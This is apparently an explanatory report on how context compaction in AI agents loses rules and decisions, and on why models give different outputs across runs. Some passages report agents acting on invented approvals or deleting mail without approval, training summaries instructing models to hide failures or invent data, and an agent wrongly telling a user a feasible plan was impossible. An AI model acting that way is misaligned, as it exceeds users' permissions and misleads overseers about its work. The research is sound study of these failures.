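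By the same arithmetic, compacting early has limited benefit. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, summaries kept about 90 percent of the planted instructions when the history had 10,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with Pi's summary prompt kept 36 percent. An agent that compacted every 10,000 tokens would need about ten compactions to reach 100,000, and if each kept 90 percent of the instructions, about 35 percent would remain (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

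### Finished tasks and settled questions

A summary can obscure how much of a task is done, even when the agent can still look up the facts. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the model MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent can look up lost information. They took runs that had reached the last step, where the agent only had to declare the task finished, and sampled ten possible next actions. The agent declared the task finished in 66.6 percent of the samples when it had the full history, but in only 44.6 percent when it had a summary written under the tightest limit, 2,000 tokens.

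When it had only the most recent text that fitted the same budget, it stopped in 77.2 percent of cases. The exact text of the latest exchanges was a better guide to whether the task was finished than a summary of everything. But at the tightest budget, agents with summaries completed 72.8 percent of tasks, compared with 42.2 percent for agents that kept only recent text. Agents that continued from a summary attempted more actions that the applications rejected and repeated more of their earlier actions. A budget of 2,000 tokens is far below what commercial products use, but the difference at the last step persisted at 8,000 tokens.

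Woolford and Suzuki's case shows how a summary can make an agent more cautious. An agent using the model Qwen3.8-27B was writing an extension for Pi to remove stray spaces and line breaks from text copied from the terminal. It had found a way to intercept Pi's own copy function and, in its thinking text, had decided to use it. After the first compaction, the agent told the user that no such way existed and delivered a workaround.

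The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in 13 of 35 with Pi's default summary. Pi leaves out thinking text when it asks for a summary, so the summariser never received the decision, and 26 of the 35 summaries contained a flat statement that the plan was impossible. Several agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to intercept the copy.

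Agents without compaction also raised doubts about the plan, but the text that had resolved those doubts was still in their input. After compaction, the doubts were unresolved again, and most agents chose the safer course. The negative statements in the summaries did not clearly predict which Qwen runs would abandon the plan, so they were not the whole cause. With the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, however, none of the 20 runs that used Pi's summary kept the plan.

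Woolford and Suzuki chose this session because compaction had derailed it, so their figures do not measure how common the problem is. They also built the method that did best, a mechanical compactor that keeps all the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word. It preserved the plan in 24 of 35 runs.

### Entries that are false or out of date

A summary can also contain permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries written by small open models with a list of what each task allowed. On new test cases, between 1.2 and 2.4 percent of summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1 and 1.3 percent a false approval. In one example, a colleague approved a name change and later withdrew the approval. The summary presented the approval as still valid with a condition attached, and the agent made the change in two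 of four runs. When Chu replaced the misleading sentences with neutral filler, the agent never made the change.

Across two sets of such reruns, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Removing invented restrictions had no significant effect in the main planned test. The rates are low, but a long task can involve dozens of summaries.

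Chu also cites a report by OpenAI on summaries its models wrote during training. Some of these contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. This shows how closely agents follow their summaries, but it does not by itself show that the entries were false, since many successful actions must also have come from a summary.

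A mistake in stored memory can last much longer, because the harness may load it into every later session. The evidence from 2026 on such mistakes mostly concerns permissions. By Chu's account, Cerruti and colleagues found that models' notes can make an unauthorised request look authorised, and that other agents then act on the request. Zhan and colleagues found that recording who had authorised what sharply reduced unauthorised actions.

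Other notes are true when written and become wrong later. A note that a server is only for testing becomes dangerous once the company starts using it for customers. A note that a user prefers quick action may suit a coding project but do harm in an email account. An overlooked instruction to be proactive might have done this in Yue's case. The permission studies do not show how often everyday assistants act on outdated facts.

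Retrieval can mislead an agent even when the record is accurate. In Woolford and Suzuki's runs, one agent searched the saved history, found only part of what it needed, and concluded that something it had already tested had "never actually been verified". Another recovered its earlier searches but not the conclusions it had drawn from them, and carried on as if its information were complete.

### What helps

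Asking for better summaries is the easiest remedy, but it isn't enough. OpenCode already prompts for constraints, and Wang and colleagues found that a summary prompt written specifically to preserve constraints kept fewer than 40 percent of them in the chat setting.

Keeping rules out of the summary works better. The harness can store them separately and add them to the input after every compaction, a technique developers call pinning. In Chen's tests, this added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Rules in the system message, which the harness did not compact, also remained fully effective. Wang and colleagues collected rules automatically, using a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds each constraint to a list. The list contained more than 90 percent of the planted instructions. With it, models chose the compliant answer to a two-option question in 93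 to 96 percent of cases, up from about 54 percent.

Pinning returns a rule to the context window but does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In the recreated inbox experiment, repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Chen's tests ended in one request and one action, whereas an agent working through a mailbox has many more chances to go wrong. Models also sometimes make poor use of text that is still in the window.

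Salle and colleagues tried keeping a complete log on disk so that lost information could be recovered. They also tried deleting old tool results, removing thinking text before summarising, and having a smaller model write the summary. None of these consistently beat the default summary. With the log, the two models with large windows scored about the same on the research papers as without it, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. A log might still help with rules and decisions that these task scores do not reflect.

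A log helps only if the agent searches it, and an agent whose summary contains no trace of a decision has little reason to look for one. Agents using Woolford and Suzuki's own compactor could search the full history, but only eight of their 37 lookups concerned the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the lost plan, and five of the six runs then carried it out. When the researchers removed the text describing what was missing and how to recover it, no agent looked up the design.

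Training can also make models better at continuing from summaries. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to keep its token probabilities after compaction close to those it would have had with the full history. Its success rate was 4.6 percentage points higher on a search benchmark and 4.3 points higher on a programming benchmark than with training on task success alone. They did not test whether the model kept users' rules any better.

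For actions that are hard to undo, software outside the model can enforce approval. An email program could let the agent read and label messages but refuse every deletion until the user presses a button. The check would still work after any number of compactions, because it does not depend on the model's input. The agent must not be able to change the check, and someone has to decide in advance which actions need it. It also works only for rules that a program can test. Software can block a deletion or an edit to a protected folder, but it cannot easily tell whether an agent is working in the careful, step-by-step way that a user asked for. Users may have to repeat such instructions after each compaction.

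## Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model can give two different replies to exactly the same text. Most of the difference comes from sampling, which a developer can usually switch off. A smaller part comes from rounding errors on the servers, which remain when sampling is off. Over longer periods, the provider may also change the model or the software that runs it.

### From scores to a chosen token

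A function called softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

where e is about 2.718 and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the same calculation, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

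| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how much more likely a higher-scoring token is than a lower-scoring one, but not their ranking. A token that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at temperature 2.

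To sample, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects the first token, one between 0.67 and 0.91 the second, and anything higher the third. The number comes from an algorithm whose output depends entirely on a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed and probabilities always produce the same token.

A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and together they can have a noticeable chance of being drawn, so developers often remove them before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to total 1. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example total 0.91, so the third is dropped and the first two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p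 may keep a single token when that token is very likely, and hundreds when the probabilities are spread out.

At temperature zero, the formula would require division by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats this setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. If two tokens tie exactly, the software typically picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, so the choice is still not random.

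Users of hosted models often don't know which settings apply. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) queried several hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, without specifying a temperature, and none of the services disclosed its defaults. A setting may also have less effect than expected. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions in more than 99 percent of runs at temperature 0.7, until the researchers also set top-p below 1.

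### How one token changes a long answer

Even small chances of a different token add up over a long reply. Suppose a model gives 99 percent probability to one token at every step and 1 percent to another. Two runs then agree on a given token with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.98. They agree on all 500 tokens of a reply in about one of every 22,000 pairs of runs.

Once two replies to the same prompt differ, the rest of their text can be completely different. When a user asks for a proof, the reply might begin with "Suppose" in one run and "Let" in another. Starting with "Suppose" makes a proof by contradiction more likely, while starting with "Let" makes a direct construction more likely. The two replies may not share a single sentence, even though both are correct.

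### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, which removes most of the variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 99 percent of repeated runs at temperature 0.7 and in 24 percent at temperature zero.

How much variation remains depends on the model and the prompt. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran three programming prompts 50 times each. Claude Opus 4.5 produced between 3 and 10 different files per prompt, and Mistral Medium produced between 42 and 50. RNJ-1, running locally, produced the same file every time for two prompts, and for the third, only the first run differed. A single changed character makes a file count as different, so these counts include purely cosmetic differences.

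The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, a format called floating point, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

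A model's scores depend on many such sums. But the same numbers added in the same order always give the same result, so rounding explains the variation only if something changes the order.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, perform thousands of operations in parallel. Some GPU operations add partial results in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation for why the same prompt gives different answers, but a model's ordinary computation of a reply doesn't need those operations. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit.

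The lab attributes the differences to changes in batch size. To use its GPUs efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, adjust to that number. Each GPU core can add up one request's numbers by itself when there are many requests, but when there are few, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits one long sum among several cores and combines the partial totals. This groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding.

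A server can be deterministic and still give users different results for the same prompt. An identical batch of requests would produce identical replies, but each user controls only one request in the batch. The other requests affect the order in which the server adds numbers, though none of their text enters the user's reply.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that caching can have the same effect. If a server processes 100 tokens together and the next 50 one at a time, it groups the sums differently than if it processes all 150 together. The rounding can therefore change depending on whether part of a conversation is already in the cache, even though the model receives the same text.

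### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab then measured the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 must have split again many times, since no single version appeared more than 78 times.

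The lab next replaced the kernels for three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) with batch-invariant versions, which add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In attention, for example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 at one moment and into a different number of groups at another. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, so it divides the same tokens into three groups of 256 and a final group of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

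The new kernels still ran in parallel, so parallel processing alone cannot have caused the 80 versions. The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, got a similar result with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with the normal kernels, and only one distinct output in each test with batch-invariant kernels.

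Even with batch invariance, a different type or number of GPUs can change the order of the additions. Xin and colleagues promise identical output only when the hardware, the software and its settings all stay the same.

### Near-ties and long reasoning

At temperature zero, a rounding error matters only if it changes which token has the highest score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening when the same question was run under two server configurations. In the first, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the second, "know" had 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. The replies differed from that word on.

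In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside other requests and compared the probabilities up to the point where the replies diverged. About 90 percent of the probabilities hardly moved, while roughly 1 percent varied by 5 percentage points. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted most, and those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The pattern was similar on four types of GPU and in models from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

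Softmax explains this. The rounding errors in the scores were about equally large everywhere, but softmax makes their effect on a probability p roughly proportional to p(1 − p). Adding 0.1 to the score of one of two tokens raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but a probability of 0.990 to only 0.991. A model is therefore most sensitive to these errors where it has several plausible continuations, and a longer reply contains more such places.

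Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding could also substantially affect text generated above temperature zero. It can change individual draws, but it adds little randomness compared with the sampling itself. With the same seed, a shift of 5 percentage points in the token probabilities changes the selected token in about one draw in twenty, and without a fixed seed the draw would vary anyway.

Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they generate thousands of tokens before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper by Yuan and colleagues, tested four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. It repeated the tests in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice, uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.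 FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps slightly more digits, and FP32 uses 32 bits.

One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave diverging replies to more than 90 percent of the questions in a maths test under BF16, but to only 2.2 percent under FP32. On harder competition problems, the length of its BF16 replies had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 119 and 211 tokens for the two models without long reasoning.

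Yuan and colleagues repeat the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab disputes, but their measurements don't depend on it. More digits make each rounding error smaller, so fewer near-ties flip. Batch invariance makes the errors the same every time without shrinking them. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so the team built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

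In the two studies of probabilities, Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with large ones. But Yuan's team compared different numbers of GPUs at each batch size, whereas Fu's team used a single GPU and changed the accompanying prompts. Neither result supports a simple rule that a busier server is less consistent.

### What identical output costs

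Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they give up some of the adjustments that make GPUs fast. With Thinking Machines Lab's first version, an 8-billion-weight model took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds normally. A better attention kernel reduced the 55 seconds to 42. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

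In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that switching on that mode cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by 24 to 36 percent on a fixed set of requests. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed repeatable output, the server's speed fell by 55 percent, from 931 tokens per second to 415, because all 11 shared the same slow kernels.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels. After every few dozen tokens, the server checks them by recomputing them together in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the results match, it releases the tokens to the user. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the recomputed one and continues from there. Checking many tokens at once is much more efficient than generating them one by one, and requests that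 don't need repeatable output skip the check. In the example with 11 requests, the server maintained 911 tokens per second.

The check rarely fails, because near-ties are uncommon. Gond and colleagues compared replies generated alone with replies to the same requests on a busy server. Many matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most diverged almost completely. Even in their least favourable workload, with every request checked, the server had to regenerate only 11 percent of the tokens.

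Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown further. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation often arises when the serving software chooses a kernel based on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes these choices in advance for the expected traffic. On two larger models running on four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, although the worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Detent needs a good traffic forecast, since it could take more than four times as long with settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right ones.

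Anyone who runs an open model can now switch on repeatable output in either program. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so the output can be repeatable even when the temperature is above zero. However, Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

New kernels can also reintroduce the problem. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined published kernels that AI agents had written and found that 19 of the 83 relevant ones were not batch-invariant. The usual tests don't detect this because they accept any result within a small tolerance of the correct value. When the researchers added a check for batch invariance and returned the failures to the agents, the share of batch-invariant kernels rose from 68 to 92 percent, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

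Customers of hosted models have less control. According to its 2024 documentation, OpenAI let customers set a seed and gave them a code identifying the server configuration, but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

A model can give the same output every time and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents using three commercial models answered 20 questions five times each. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same sequence of actions each time they answered a question, but they were right only 85 and 75 percent of the time, respectively. At temperature 0.7, their actions varied more and their accuracy did not change.

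A model's answers can also vary and all be correct. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct birthplaces for Feynman. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B with greedy decoding on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. The effect could be larger on harder tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the result.

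Repeatable replies help with debugging even when they are wrong, because a developer who changes one line of a prompt knows that any difference in the reply comes from that line. But greedy decoding shows only one of the replies a model could give, so the developer may learn little about how the model behaves in general.

### The case for variation

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic output should not be the normal goal. They point out that a model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that reducing it to one reply hides other lines of reasoning, the model's uncertainty and rare dangerous outputs. They distinguish three kinds of stability: identical text, a stable distribution of replies, and a stable meaning. They think most applications need the second and third, but accept that identical text is useful for debugging and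 some kinds of training.

Their main experiment used 17 models and four language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions. Claude kept between 79 and 82 percent of its original accuracy with greedy decoding, and between 85 and 91 percent with sampling. The other models showed a similar pattern.

However, the greedy condition used one answer per question, while the sampling condition used a majority vote of ten answers. The vote may account for the whole improvement. The agent experiment described above is a better test of temperature alone because it scored single runs. In that experiment, GPT-5 gained two percentage points at temperature 0.7, while Claude and Gemini gained nothing. The experiment was small, but it gives no sign that randomness alone improves answers.

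Voting is also compatible with deterministic serving. A batch-invariant server given ten different seeds produces ten different answers and can reproduce all ten the next day. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental rounding, but much of their criticism of batch-invariant kernels applies only to greedy decoding.

The argument for drawing many samples is stronger for safety testing. If a model gives a harmful reply in 1 percent of samples, a single greedy run may not show it, while 100 independent samples have a 63 percent chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A service with millions of users would produce that reply regularly. Disagreement between samples can also indicate that a model is unsure.

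Sampling also lets a model explore during training, and accidental variation is no substitute for it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers to a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the answers need to vary. But the training software often rounds differently from the serving software that generated the answers, so it computes slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one of Xin and colleagues' runs with a small model, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 as training broke down. When they used identical arithmetic in both programs and kept the sampling, the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that a statistical correction for the mismatch could also prevent it.

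### When the hosted model changes

Sampling and rounding make replies vary around a stable set of probabilities. A provider can also change the probabilities, for example by retraining the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save money, or editing a hidden system prompt. The provider may not tell users, who can easily mistake the change for ordinary randomness.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe an inexpensive way to detect such changes. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to a hosted model, requested one token in reply and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the most likely tokens. Batching makes these probabilities vary from hour to hour, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. A year of monitoring costs about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on small open models, the method could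 detect even slight retraining.

For more than four months in 2025, researchers monitored 189 models at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per model per year. They counted only very large shifts, so they probably missed smaller ones. Fireworks had nine suspected changes across 14 models, and OpenAI had none across 19. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

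Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. Hosting companies aren't obliged to run those weights unaltered. The method can't tell altered weights from new GPUs or updated software, and it works only where a service reports probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23 percent of the working endpoints did. For other services, a developer can regularly rerun a fixed set of prompts and compare the replies with saved ones, but would need many more tokens to detect a change of the same size.

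## What variation between runs does to tasks and test scores

Variation between runs matters most when it decides whether a task succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same change to Django, a widely used web framework. The temperature was zero and the first 93 tokens matched, but then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second looked through a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

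### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k

A test score averages these values over all the tasks. When k is 1, both are the ordinary success rate.

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in usefulness. For example, one agent might solve each task with probability 0.8, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

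| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | nearly 100% | 17% |
| Predictable agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The erratic agent is more useful for writing a program that comes with good tests, because the harness can retry until the tests pass. Retrying a payment may send the money twice, so the predictable agent is safer for that job, provided someone knows which tasks it can't do.

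In real agents, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 467 tasks that involved calling web services, and ran each task five times. Depending on the model, 85 to 92 percent of tasks succeeded at least once, but only 42 to 86 percent succeeded all five times.

### Why a few runs are not enough

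In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run each task m times, count c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47 percent. Cubing 0.8 would give 51 percent, and that shortcut is too high on average.

These formulas are correct on average, but a small set of runs can mislead. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) and look perfectly reliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one agent on one office task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

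Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Across all the tasks, 25 percent moved between pass, partial credit and failure. When the researchers repeated the runs with the same settings on 50 of those tasks, 46 percent moved. At the earlier rate, a random selection of 50 tasks should have included about 13 unstable ones, but they found 23, so five runs were too few to measure even the instability reliably.

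### Long tasks and the repair of errors

Most agent tasks take many steps. If each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of going right and a single error ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

In practice errors cluster, although this calculation assumes they are independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs, most of which have every step labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3 percent of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40 percent of those after a wrong one. For command-line work, the figures were 5 and 58 percent.

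Long tasks can succeed more often when errors cluster in fewer runs, because the same number of errors then leaves more runs with none. Wan and colleagues built chains of up to 20 subtasks and also tested the subtasks separately. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9 percent of the single subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would solve about 35 percent of the longest chains (0.949^20), but it solved 72.7 percent. Part of this gap comes from lenient grading, since a chain could pass even if some intermediate results were wrong.

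Success on longer tasks can also fall below the rate predicted from short ones. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. At that rate, tasks about four times as long would succeed 33 percent of the time (0.758^4), but only 22 percent did. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in their errors. But persistence alone cannot push success below the prediction, because the prediction already assumes that agents never recover from an error. The later steps must have been harder, or the agent must have become more likely to make errors as the run grew longer.

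An agent that repairs its errors can do much better than 37 percent. If it still errs on 1 percent of steps but notices and fixes half of those errors, it finishes 100 steps successfully about 61 percent of the time (0.995^100). If it fixes nine out of ten, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a model in which an error first contaminates a run and may later ruin it, and similarly concludes that success over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs errors.

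How often agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked 76 percent of their first mistakes in their reasoning, yet still solved the task in 72 percent of runs with a mistake, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but recovered in only 19 percent of runs, because they rarely got feedback on whether a fix had worked.

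Stronger models are not necessarily much better at recovering from their mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) paused computer-use agents partway through runs that were going wrong and let them continue without hints. The best agents recovered in only 22 to 24 percent of cases, and never when the error was in the plan. One of them, GPT-5.5, solved 85 percent of tasks from a clean start. An agent can follow a wrong plan to the wrong result without seeing the kind of visible error that a wrong click often produces.

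### Reliability as models become more capable

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from the success rate. They run each task five times and score the consistency of its outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs. They also compare which kinds of action an agent takes in different runs and in what order, and measure how much the time, money and computing used vary relative to the average.

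One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Success rates rose substantially over that period. Overall reliability, which covers consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of an agent's stated confidence, improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the assistant tasks. Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but took them in a different order, and their costs varied widely. These differences make an agent harder to audit and budget for, even when its answers are right.

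Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Wan and colleagues used a different measure, and their results seem to contradict this pattern. The small GPT-5.4-mini fell 26 points between its ordinary success rate and its five-out-of-five rate (pass^5), while the leading models fell by 2 to 4 points. A small model that fails a hard task every time is perfectly consistent by Rabanser's measure, but it gets no credit for that task in pass^5. The web-service tasks were also easy for the leading models, so their results had little room to vary.

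### Randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans

An agent's results can also vary between runs because the instructions can be read in several ways, or because it finds different plans, some more fragile than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried to separate these causes on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36 percent in all ten.

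To remove randomness, the researchers ran three small open models at temperature zero with batch-invariant serving. Pass^3 rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen3-VL. All three models still solved some tasks in only one or two of three runs, so randomness in the model does not fully explain the variation between runs. Small changes in what appears on the screen may also contribute. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

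They then rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. Finally, they let a model study earlier runs of each task, write a plan based on what had worked, and revise the plan after more runs.

| pass^3 (percent) | Original instructions | Clear instructions | Clear instructions and a plan | Clear instructions and a revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 61.8 | 65.1 |
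| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, but users would probably gain less, because the researchers took the missing details from the program that graded the tasks. Plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The planning step relied on knowing which earlier runs had really succeeded, which an ordinary user may not know.

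Feedback during the task had a larger effect. A simulated user told the agent what was wrong after each failure and allowed up to five retries. Kimi's pass^3 rose to 63.4 percent, compared with 49.6 percent when the agent could retry but was told only that it had failed. An agent that seems unreliable may therefore be making a different guess each time about something its user never specified, in which case asking the user a question would help more than lowering the temperature.

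### What a single-run leaderboard can show

Leaderboards rank models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, often after one run of each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by chance. They tested three open models with two harnesses on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and repeated the whole test ten times for each setting, for a total of 60,000 runs. The same agent's best and worst scores out of ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it cut one model's average from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

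A typical agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two agents at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs roughly 16σ²/d² full test runs, where σ is the standard deviation. A five-point difference takes two runs per agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. Announcements of new models often highlight gains of two or three points, which a single run cannot establish on a test like this one.

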